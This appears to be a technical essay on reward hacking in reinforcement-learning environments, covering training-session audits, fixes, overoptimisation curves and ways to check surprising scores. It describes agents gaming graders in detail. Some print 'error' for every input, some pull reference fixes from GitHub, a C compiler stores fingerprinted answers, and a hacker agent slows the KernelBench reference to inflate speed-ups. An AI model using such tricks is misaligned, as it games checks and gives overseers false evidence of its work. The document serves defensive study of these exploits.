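Every one to three days, the team audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They extracted one record per session, with the text, reward and metadata from every tool the agents had used, any errors, and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

- They looked for events that should never happen, such as two final results in one session or an infinite reward.
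- They measured how many sessions the environment or the infrastructure had crashed.
- They searched for suspicious patterns, such as agents reading the grader's files or downloading from code-hosting sites, and feedback that looked like a reference answer.
- They looked for large clusters of identical scores, and reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had built.

Clusters of identical scores can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. Honest attempts at a large program rarely fail the same tests, so their scores vary. In one environment, organisations had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run. Of 225 sessions, 53 scored exactly 28.74, which is what a program earns by printing "error" for every input. That score was 75% of the best honest score, so someone who looked only at the top rollouts could have missed the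 exploit.

For each of the three best sessions, the team rebuilt the submission from the record of file edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding against the raw logs before changing anything.

### What the audits found

These are the main categories. An environment can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Typical example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference | Feedback contains the answer or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
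| Recoverable solution | Agents can find the solution in old versions of the code or online | 14 |
| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch runs an existing one | 15 |
| Constant-answer floor | "Always fail" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Reward design | Passive play scores as well as active play | 11 |
| Lookup table | A program stores the answers to public tests | 2 |
| Crashed sessions | Memory limits and stalled servers end the attempt | 49 |
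| Misgrading and broken tasks | The reference is wrong, or no solution can pass | 34 |
| Interference between agents | Several agents use the same files or grader at once | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | The environment blocks honest work | 23 |

The counts measure how many environments needed a fix, not how often the model exploited the fault. Leaked references were the most widespread problem, but some of those leaks may not have increased the model's reward.

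Several of the faults give honest work too low a score. The team could rerun or drop a session that crashed, but if the environment returned a false zero, training treated it as a real result. If thorough testing made a session more likely to run out of memory, for example, the model would learn to test less.

When the team blocked one way of getting a solution, agents often found another. In OpenSWE, a set of bug-fixing tasks, agents could find the official fix in the code's version history. In one audit after the team removed that history, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and earned about 87% of the total reward.

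Answers can also leak through what the model has memorised. In a cricket-betting environment, its bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, which suggests it had memorised some of the results. In a catastrophe-insurance simulator, the team altered the historical storms so that the model could not recognise the season.

### A graphics driver that rejected every program

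Another environment asked organisations to write a graphics driver. A driver has to compile shaders, small programs that calculate what appears on the screen, and reject shaders that contain errors. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the correct result was a rejection, so a driver that rejected everything passed those tests without being able to compile any shaders.

The three best sessions scored 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from always reporting failure. Without those points, they would have scored about 0.14 to 0.15 each, less than half the best honest driver's 0.37.

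The model learned from groups of 16 attempts at the same task. If one attempt uses the exploit and scores 0.76 while the other 15 score 0.37, the standard GRPO formula gives that attempt an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size. Because all agents in the organisation share the reward, training would then reinforce everything they wrote in that attempt, including work unrelated to the exploit.

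### A compiler that stored its answers

In a third environment, organisations had to write a compiler for the C programming language. Agents could read the test programs and had access to gcc, a standard C compiler, which their own compiler needed for the last steps of building a program. They could therefore run gcc on each test and store the correct output. The designers had expected someone to try this, so the grader also used altered copies of the tests, with different variable names and spacing.

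One agent got around this by replacing every name with a placeholder, removing comments and spaces, and storing the correct output under a fingerprint of what was left. For example, `total = price + 4` and `x=y+4` both become `_=_+4`. The stored answers matched all 518 altered programs. The agent's compiler scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

The team then made deeper changes, such as writing numbers in another notation and adding unnecessary brackets. The table now failed on 98.6% of the programs. But an agent could learn to undo these changes too, so the team thinks the only complete fix is to generate new test programs for each build.

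### Scores that pay nothing for guessing

The graphics driver's score was high because most of the tests had the same answer. Chance-corrected scoring removes the credit that someone could earn without telling the cases apart. One version, called Youden's $J$, treats valid and invalid cases separately:

$$J=\text{share of valid cases accepted}+\text{share of invalid cases rejected}-1.$$

Under Youden's $J$, a driver that rejects everything scores $0+1-1=0$, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose there are 7 valid shaders and 93 invalid ones. A driver that rejects everything passes 93% of the tests, while one that accepts 5 of the valid shaders and rejects 60 of the invalid ones passes only 65% but has a $J$ of about 0.36.

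Scoring valid and invalid cases separately can still reward guessing if the formula combines the two scores badly. A cryptography environment multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones. Always giving the same verdict earned $1\times0=0$, but flipping a coin earned $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The team calculated that a coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partly working reference program. Under Youden's $J$, a coin flip earns zero on average.

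That average includes negative scores, and designers should be careful about raising them to zero. If they did, a coin flipper would average about 0.19 on two valid and two invalid cases, because its unlucky results would no longer cancel out its lucky ones.

For scores that aren't based on accepting and rejecting, designers can set the zero point at the result of a trivial policy. If $s$ is the raw score, $b$ the trivial policy's score and $a$ the best possible score, the corrected score is

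$$\frac{s-b}{a-b}.$$

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, calculates $b$ from answers that contain no information, such as an empty string or a random label. In several of General Reasoning's machine-learning environments, the zero point was too low, so an organisation could score highly by predicting the average every time.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a looser test, in which an agent that does nothing must score below a reference agent. Even this test can expose serious faults. In a project to translate database code, an empty submission had beaten the real agent on every headline measure published until then. One measure treated two empty outputs as a perfect match.

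For training, though, trivial policies should score close to zero, because otherwise they can outscore the learner's poor early attempts. One chemistry environment in *Avalon-M1* asked for the ingredients of a given molecule. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, while wrong answers from genuine attempts averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Even if a correct answer scores 1, a learner that can't yet solve the problem will score higher by copying the molecule than by trying to answer.

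*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so giving no credit for them would penalise correct refusals. One of General Reasoning's fixes instead gives credit for the easy cases in proportion to the agent's success on the harder ones. An agent that solves half of the harder cases gets half credit for the easy ones, and an agent that always does nothing gets none.

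### Is the policy the best auditor?

The Avalon-M1 team concludes that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of fault first came to light in rollouts, not in code review. The compiler case supports this, since the model found a weakness in a defence that people had built against that kind of exploit. But the team did not compare the model with a prompted attacker on the same environments, so the evidence shows only that the model found faults the earlier audits had missed. Scoring a driver that always fails, or a program that always prints "error", would also have exposed many of the faults before launch, with no training needed.

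A model may have already learned an exploit by the time an audit finds it. Each training step used 3,200 rollouts at first and up to 14,400 later. If each rollout was one session, an audit of 100,000 sessions covered about 31 steps early in the run and about 7 near the end. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the word "midnight" became established in only 18 steps.

General Reasoning's method for choosing environments could make this worse. It favoured environments where the average reward was changing fastest, so a newly discovered exploit would attract more training on the broken environment. Repairing the environment would also change the reward quickly, and the extra training might then help the model unlearn the exploit. Despite the faults, the model's average on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Without a matching run on clean environments, nobody can tell how much the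 faults held it back.

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer figures for the damage. In one early run, the model copied exposed reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at a set of software tasks. These made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward, so much of what the model learned from was copying.

In another part of the project, a language model graded office tasks and was too lenient about badly formed commands. One attempt got full marks although the software had rejected 90 of its commands. The rewards of the model being trained collapsed three times, at steps 97, 146 and 187, and the team restarted from steps 70, 130 and 170, discarding 60 steps of training in total. After the last repair, training stayed stable until step 270.

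Developers should still audit the main run, because its rollouts show what the real model does on the real tasks. They already have the rollouts, so the extra work is mostly reading them. But if they wait until the main run to look for faults that a trivial policy or a separate trial run could have exposed, they risk teaching the model to cheat, and that habit can spread to other tasks.

### Prompted attacks before training

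Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* team did more of this work in advance. The team removed leftover files and later code versions that could reveal solutions before its hack agent attacked the coding environments. It gave the agent examples of exploits from early experiments and asked it to look for new ones. A separate agent reviewed four attempts at each task and flagged wrong solutions that had passed and correct ones that had failed.

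During training, another model checked for hacks and set their rewards to zero before advantages were calculated. If 4 of 16 attempts pass and one of those is a hack, MiMo's formula, which subtracts the group's average reward, would give the hack an advantage of $+0.75$. Setting its reward to zero changes that to about $-0.19$, so training discourages the hack. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes another model for coding agents, instead excludes confirmed hacks from training, which prevents the model from learning them but doesn't actively discourage them.

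Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of MiMo's rollouts throughout training. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean nearly 500 hacks per step, not counting any the checker missed. General Reasoning later found that 519 of 2,698 tasks in Xiaomi's public release still contained the reference implementation. The release may differ from the environments Xiaomi screened, so this doesn't prove that the hack agent missed those tasks.

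Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate the repairs too, using three prompted language-model agents and no training. A hacker tries to pass a task's checks without doing the task. A fixer changes the checks to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly to make sure it is still possible. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

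The hacker can read the grader's code, which a policy in training normally can't. This access helped on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, and the hacker found that it could slow down the reference, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found the trick.

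After the loop, a stronger model's success rate with known KernelBench exploits fell from 62% to 0%. The loop helped less on Terminal Bench, where the command-line tasks are more varied. The stronger model's success rate there fell from 39% to 17% when it looked for its own exploits, and from 50% to 39% when it used ones that people had documented. The new checks also accepted 65.2% of honest solutions, down from 76.1%.

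The KernelBench result needed an extra repair. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer blocked a standard function that the reference didn't use but honest solutions did, and the final checks rejected every honest attempt. After the fixer relaxed two of the defences, the checks accepted 98% of the stronger model's honest solutions and still blocked every attack in the test.

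Rajan found a similar problem with repairs to programming tasks, where 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote rejected the known correct solution. Developers should therefore run every repair against several honest solutions before training on it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) develops the hacker-fixer loop further. According to Rajan, the new version cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

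## What a trial run costs and what a clean one proves

Training a learner on a draft reward takes more compute than prompting a model to look for loopholes in it. How much more depends on the learner and the environment. Researchers report the amount of training in different units. Robotics and game papers usually give environment steps, where one step is one round of actions in the simulator. Language-model papers more often give GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour, so a large cluster uses many GPU hours in each hour it runs.

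Bora trained the humanoid on one laptop GPU, running 2,048 copies side by side for 24 steps in each of 13,500 iterations. That makes about 664 million steps, or 154 days of continuous movement for a single robot. Most methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained 40 policies per reward search, with eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds. Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model against flawed judges. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a far larger system at OpenAI to train teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek.

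| Training | Experience collected | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Bora: one humanoid policy, four stages | 664 million steps | One laptop GPU |
| *A Bird's-Eye View*: one full reward search | 40 million steps, or 800 million on Assistax | CPUs for Meta-World and MuJoCo |
| Lyu and colleagues: one main run | 76,800 answers | 4.8 GPU hours on average |
| Lyu and colleagues: 46 runs, pilots and audits | About 3.5 million answers in the 46 runs | 242 GPU hours |
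| Baker and colleagues: up to the fourth strategy | 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps | 34 hours on a large distributed system |
| Baker and colleagues: up to the fifth strategy | 380 million episodes, or 91 billion steps | About 98 hours at the same speed |

A step for one learner can take far more compute than a step for another. Bora's policy was a network with three layers of 128 units, while each of Lyu and colleagues' answers could run to 1,536 tokens (words or parts of words) from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Exploits can also shorten a run. Lyu and colleagues' runs took 5.5 to 7 hours when no exploit took over and 2.7 hours on average when one did, because answers like "{" are short. A sudden speedup is therefore a good reason to read the answers.

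Large language-model runs use far more compute. Avalon-M1's run used between 640,000 and 2.9 million rollouts, each of which could involve several copies of a much larger model. For a developer planning such a run, the useful figure is the trial's compute as a share of the main run's. Suppose a trial takes 5% of the main run's compute, and an uncaught exploit would waste half of the main run. The trial then saves compute on average if it has more than a 10% chance of catching such an exploit, even before counting any harm from a model that has learned to cheat.

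### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek study shows how long a run may need to be. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if the seekers can't see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. The arena contains boxes, two ramps and an arrangement of walls that changes between episodes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but the reward includes no points for doing so. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

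In early versions, the arena had no edge. Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The team then enclosed the arena and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

After that fix, the two teams developed a series of strategies, each a response to the one before:

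| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run and seekers chase | Early in training | Not given |
| Hiders lock boxes together to make a fort | 25 million | 6 |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the fort | 100 million | 26 |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from the fort | 110 million | 28 |
| Seekers ride on boxes to reach the fort | 380 million | 98 |
| Hiders lock every box before building | More than 380 million | More than 98 |

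Baker and colleagues timed only the fourth strategy, ramp defence, which took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes in their standard set-up. The hours in the table are estimated from that speed and the approximate episode counts in their account. Those counts put ramp defence slightly earlier than 132.3 million episodes.

The fifth strategy, box surfing, exploits the fact that an agent can push itself in any direction even when it isn't standing on the ground. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box and grabs it. When the seeker pushes itself forward, the box slides along too, and the seeker rides it to the fort and jumps in.

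The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted chasing and forts, but not box surfing. Ramp defence appeared after about 110 million episodes, and box surfing took about 270 million more. A cautious team could have trained for three times as long as ramp defence took to appear, stopped at 330 million episodes, and concluded that the seekers would find no new strategies.

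The reward would not have helped much in spotting the change. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a new skill can appear without a clear improvement in either team's score. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, but box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement.

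Besides a long run, the agents needed large batches of experience and a complex enough arena to reach the later stages. Each update in the standard set-up used 64,000 short chunks of play. OpenAI notes in its post on the study that with 16,000 or fewer, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of episodes allowed. In a simpler arena with one agent on each side, no walls and fixed starting positions, they reached only two of the six stages. A smaller or simpler trial could therefore have missed box surfing however often the team repeated it.

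Small changes to the reward also changed how long a strategy took to appear. In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers and were penalized for standing near the walls after the preparation phase. They took about 70 billion samples to learn to push the immobile seekers into a corner during that phase and trap them there with boxes. Without the penalty, they learned this in 35 billion samples, and with the penalty applied throughout the episode, they took 140 billion. A run long enough to reveal a loophole in one version of a draft reward may therefore be too short for the next.

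### Over-optimisation curves

Box surfing was a new skill that appeared late. A learned reward model can instead fail gradually, as the intended reward rises, levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern, which they called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay for human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold reward, served as the intended reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models as drafts. They then trained language models on the drafts with PPO and tracked the gold reward.

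They measured how far each policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

This is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy favours answers that used to be rare. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the gold reward in the reinforcement-learning runs followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

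Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the draft, and a larger $\beta$ means the draft fails sooner. The slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the reward peaks at about $d=20$ and is back to zero at about $d=55$. It is 4.2 at $d=10$, 5.0 at the peak and 3.1 at $d=40$.

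Whatever the constants, the policy loses all its gains at $e\approx2.7$ times the distance at which the intended reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, $D$ grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the intended reward peaked at step 1,000, the gains would be gone by about step 2,700. A trial run that stopped at step 800 would show the intended reward still rising.

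Designers who have a held-out measure can also fit the curve to it and extrapolate. Gao and colleagues tested this with best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training and simply keeps the answer with the highest draft reward out of $n$ that the model writes. They found a slightly different curve for this method, $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They warned against relying on such extrapolation for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. A smooth curve also can't predict a phase transition like those Pan and colleagues found.

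Their other results suggest that a stronger learner doesn't always exploit a draft more. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between draft and gold reward was similar, though they compared only these two sizes. Larger reward models and more training data made the draft more robust.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve describes methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

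Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Suppose the draft comes from $M$ comparisons between answers, the policy may diverge by at most $K$, and the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the simplest version of their model, where every answer could suit every prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

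$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}}.$$

The $K$ term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance. The $M$ term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, which limits how good the best answer can be. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the data limit by only 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. Ten times as much data justifies an increase in $K$ of only about 2.3. If $K$ rises further, the policy has nothing more to gain and may start to exploit the draft's errors.

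When Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of data and used noise-free labels, this square-root-of-log rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. But a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They tested the rule only by choosing among existing answers or reweighting them, not by training a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Ten clean runs

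Designers can calculate how much a set of clean runs rules out. Suppose each run has the same chance $p$ of producing an exploit, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten runs this is about 0.26, which means that a draft that leads to an exploit in 26% of runs would still pass ten trials in a row 5% of the time. The table also gives the compute required, at Lyu and colleagues' average of 4.8 GPU hours per run.

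| Clean runs | Chance of an exploit per run still allowed | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5 |
| 3 | 63% | 14 |
| 10 | 26% | 48 |
| 30 | 10% | 144 |
| 59 | 5% | 283 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,435 |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$, so halving it takes twice as many runs. Research papers commonly use three seeds, which is too few to rule out much.

The probability that $p$ is below 26% also depends on how likely an exploit seemed before the trial, so the bound alone does not make that probability 95%. If the chance of an exploit were 26% per run, a team that used the draft for five more training runs would have a 78% chance of at least one exploit.

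Watching more rollouts from the same policy can't replace more training runs. If 10,000 independent rollouts show no exploits, the 95% upper bound on that policy's exploit rate is about 0.03% of episodes. But a training run with a different seed may produce a policy that exploits the draft reward in every episode.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every exploit. If they notice only half of the runs that contain one, the bound for ten clean runs doubles to 52%. Designers can estimate the detection rate by planting known loopholes, although exploits nobody anticipated are probably harder to spot.

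### When the bound does not apply

The bound applies only to further runs with the same learner, length, starting point and environment. If a phase transition separates a stronger learner from a weaker one, the weaker learner's clean runs are almost no evidence about the stronger one. Clean runs are equally poor evidence about longer training if the transition comes later in training. Ten hide-and-seek runs that stopped at 300 million episodes might all have been free of box surfing. The formula would then give a bound of 26%, but that bound would not apply to runs that continued to 380 million episodes.

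Changing the model's starting point can matter just as much. On the same hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' model exploited one judge in all three runs that started from planted examples and in none of the three that started without them. The experiment is small, and if three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, chance alone would produce this exact split one time in 20. But the result fits their exposure score, which put the unplanted model about 70 times below the level at which any exploit had taken over first. A developer who adds a round of fine-tuning after clean trials should therefore repeat the trials before the main run.

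Even resuming a run can change what it tests. Bora's saved checkpoints included the network but not the difficulty level the robot had reached. When the next stage of training began, the top commanded speed fell from 1.7 metres per second to 1.0 and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations, or about 98 million steps, so those steps were not a test at high speed.

Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation", which is another reason to keep auditing rollouts during the main run.

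With a fixed budget, designers have to choose between more runs and longer ones. The 380 million episodes that led to box surfing could have been split into ten runs of 38 million. Those runs would have given a 26% bound, but they would probably have ended with the hiders building forts, long before the seekers used a ramp. More seeds help find exploits that depend on a lucky early discovery, while longer runs help find exploits that build on other skills. Since designers rarely know which kind to expect, a sensible split is one run at least as long as the planned training and several shorter ones with different seeds.

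### Cheaper substitutes

Scoring trivial policies takes almost no compute, but it finds only the loopholes that someone thinks to script. Designers can also score old rollouts. CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, stores successful and failed attempts from earlier rounds. It rejects a new reward without training a policy if the successes don't score higher than the failures. CARD used about a tenth as many environment steps as the other methods, though mainly because it wrote one candidate reward per round instead of eight. This kind of check can catch a reward that favours a known failure, but it can't discover new failures.

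Comparing the draft directly with a trusted reward, if one exists, also avoids training. The result depends on which transitions are compared. The BIRD paper compared rewards on 1,024 transitions from a policy that already did the task well. Two rewards could agree on all of those and disagree completely about a situation that only an exploit would reach.

Unlike training, best-of-$n$ sampling from a language model lets designers score the same answers again each time they revise the draft reward, because the answers come from the starting model and don't depend on the draft. But it can require many more answers than training. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, over a million in total, whereas one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs used 76,800.

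Best-of-$n$ also can't search far from the starting model. Its divergence is

$$D=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only about 10 for 60,000 answers. Reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when they compared them at the same draft reward instead of the same divergence. Best-of-$n$ is therefore a reasonable first test for exploits that the starting model already produces occasionally, but not for a strategy like box surfing that depends on skills learned along the way.

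Lyu and colleagues audited the judges for known exploits in about 12 hours on a smaller GPU, out of 242 hours for the whole study.

The most obvious way to save on a trial run is to use a weaker learner, but it can miss exploits that need more skill. A strong learner can also hide flaws, making a poor reward look as good as a careful one if the designer judges drafts only by success rate. The BIRD experiments on Meta-World used a modest version of PPO because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Designers can learn more by training both a weak and a strong learner and comparing their behavior as well as their success rates.

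## How practitioners read a surprising high score

A strong learner sometimes reaches a score that its designers thought impossible. The draft reward or the environment may be flawed, the measurement may be wrong, or the policy may be a good solution that nobody foresaw. Designers need to know which explanation is right before they change anything. Patching the reward helps only if the reward is flawed, and it can steer the learner away from a good solution.

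### Four explanations

A flawed reward correctly measures something other than what its designers wanted, as the CoastRunners score did. Better sensors or a more accurate simulator would not have stopped the boat from circling.

Even when the reward is sound, a policy may score high only because of an error in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or put out their fireballs as they formed. A policy like this fails in the real game, so the obvious test is to run it there. Designers who can't do that can try a second simulator, which is less likely to have the same error.

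A faulty measurement can make the reward wrong. In an OpenAI project on the building game Minecraft, the reward for making an item depended on whether the item appeared in the player's inventory. The agent learned to click the item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid had filled. The item then appeared, although the agent had not made it and could not use it. The game did not count this as crafting, so comparing the inventory with the game's crafting record would have exposed the error.

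In an older case involving real hardware, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signal was stable enough over that time. A longer sample would probably have lowered the score.

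Good solutions can look just as suspicious. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for ways to produce entangled light particles, whose properties are linked. Krenn gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair with three linked states, and expected at most $3\times3=9$ states. A week later, the program had found a design with ten. Krenn and a supervisor spent several days working out why. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair, but in the program's design all the particles came from one crystal or all came from the other. Quantum mechanics left both possibilities open, which provided the extra state.

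The StarCraft returns above 20 also exceeded a supposed maximum, but they came from regenerating shields. A score above the maximum means that someone made a false assumption, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the mistake was about the reward or about what is possible.

A surprising high score can reflect both a real discovery and a missing constraint. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and this put mechanical strain on the machine, which the training setup had not constrained. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's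 options and successfully retrained it.

### Move 37

The best-known good solution that looked like an error is a move in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it in March 2016, at move 37 of the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver of the AlphaGo team later explained that Go players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

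During one game, some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, a colleague explaining the match to the others stopped talking for a moment. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, told Dharna and colleagues that they spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan could be. AlphaGo won, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) notes that several of its moves in that game surprised the expert commentators.

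AlphaGo's win settled the question because it was trained to win, and winning is the intended objective in Go. The rules define winning exactly, and nobody wants anything more from the winner's play. The match also took place outside the training environment, against an opponent who could have countered a trick that worked only against copies of AlphaGo.

A single win doesn't prove that Move 37 was better than the usual alternatives. In the fourth game, AlphaGo played a series of strange moves that were mistakes, and it lost. To test Move 37 by itself, someone would have to play many games from that position, some with the move and some without. If the move raised the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a reliable test would take about 1,600 games of each kind. Silver says that players now accept the move as part of Go knowledge, which is some evidence in its favour.

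A high score on a robot's reward can't settle the question in the same way, because the reward's terms are somebody's guess at what good movement is. The score shows only that the policy fits that guess. Similarly, the physicists didn't want the tokamak controller even though it did what its reward specified.

Some problems in mathematics are more like Go. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs that build large sets of grid points with no three on a line. Anyone can check such a set, however strange the program that built it. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the maximum size of these sets. But Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system also found ways to cheat. In one case, the code found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it so that it was easier to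 match. A high score from the built-in evaluator could therefore mean either a discovery or a cheat, and researchers would need to check the answer separately to know which.

### Five checks

Outside problems like these, designers have to combine weaker evidence. Five checks cover most of it.

1. **Repeat the result.** Train with several seeds and replay each policy without exploration noise.
2. **Split the reward by term.** See which terms produced the score and whether a competent attempt would earn as much from each.
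3. **Watch the best rollouts.** Use more than one camera angle, and include someone who knows the task well.
4. **Consult a held-out measure.** It should not share a sensor or a formula with the reward.
5. **Write a trivial policy that tries for the same score.** If a few lines of code can match the learner, the score doesn't require the skill that the designers wanted.

The table applies these checks to the boat race, Bora's humanoid with the twisted waist, and Move 37. Some entries are predictions, because nobody ran all five checks on any of the three.

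| Check | Boat race | Twisted waist | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Would show how often learners find the lagoon | Needs more runs, since Bora used one seed | Run AlphaGo again from the same position |
| Split by term | All points come from targets | No waist term to examine | Only one term, the win |
| Watch | The boat circles and catches fire | The waist stays at its limit | Experts suspect a mistake |
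| Held-out measure | The boat never finishes | The robot falls less often | AlphaGo beats an outside opponent |
| Trivial policy | A scripted circle would probably outscore racing | Lock the waist of a normal walker at its limit and compare rewards | No simple script would beat Lee |
| Likely explanation | Flawed reward | Flawed reward, if the robot should face forward | Good solution |

The boat race is easy to diagnose because nearly every check points to a loophole. Move 37 would have misled even an expert who relied on watching, but the held-out result and the failure of any simple script both suggest real skill.

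The twisting waist is the hardest of the three cases to interpret, because the oddity is visible only when someone watches the robot. If the designers cared only about keeping the robot upright, the twist might even be a useful discovery. They would have to decide whether they also care about joint wear or which way the robot faces.

A high score from a trivial policy can also be a false alarm, because some tasks have good simple solutions. The score is a warning only when the task was supposed to require a more sophisticated policy.

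### What experts do in practice

Studies of reward designers show a much looser process. Booth and colleagues observed 30 participants from four US research universities: 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. "Expert" here therefore means trained in reinforcement learning, but not necessarily experienced. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

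The grid had food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its task score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Every available algorithm could learn from a reward given only for not being hungry, but 97% of participants also rewarded intermediate states, such as not being thirsty. The locations of food and water changed each time a participant trained a new agent. Of the final rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. A participant who happened to get easy layouts could therefore see an agent do well and submit a reward that failed in harder ones.

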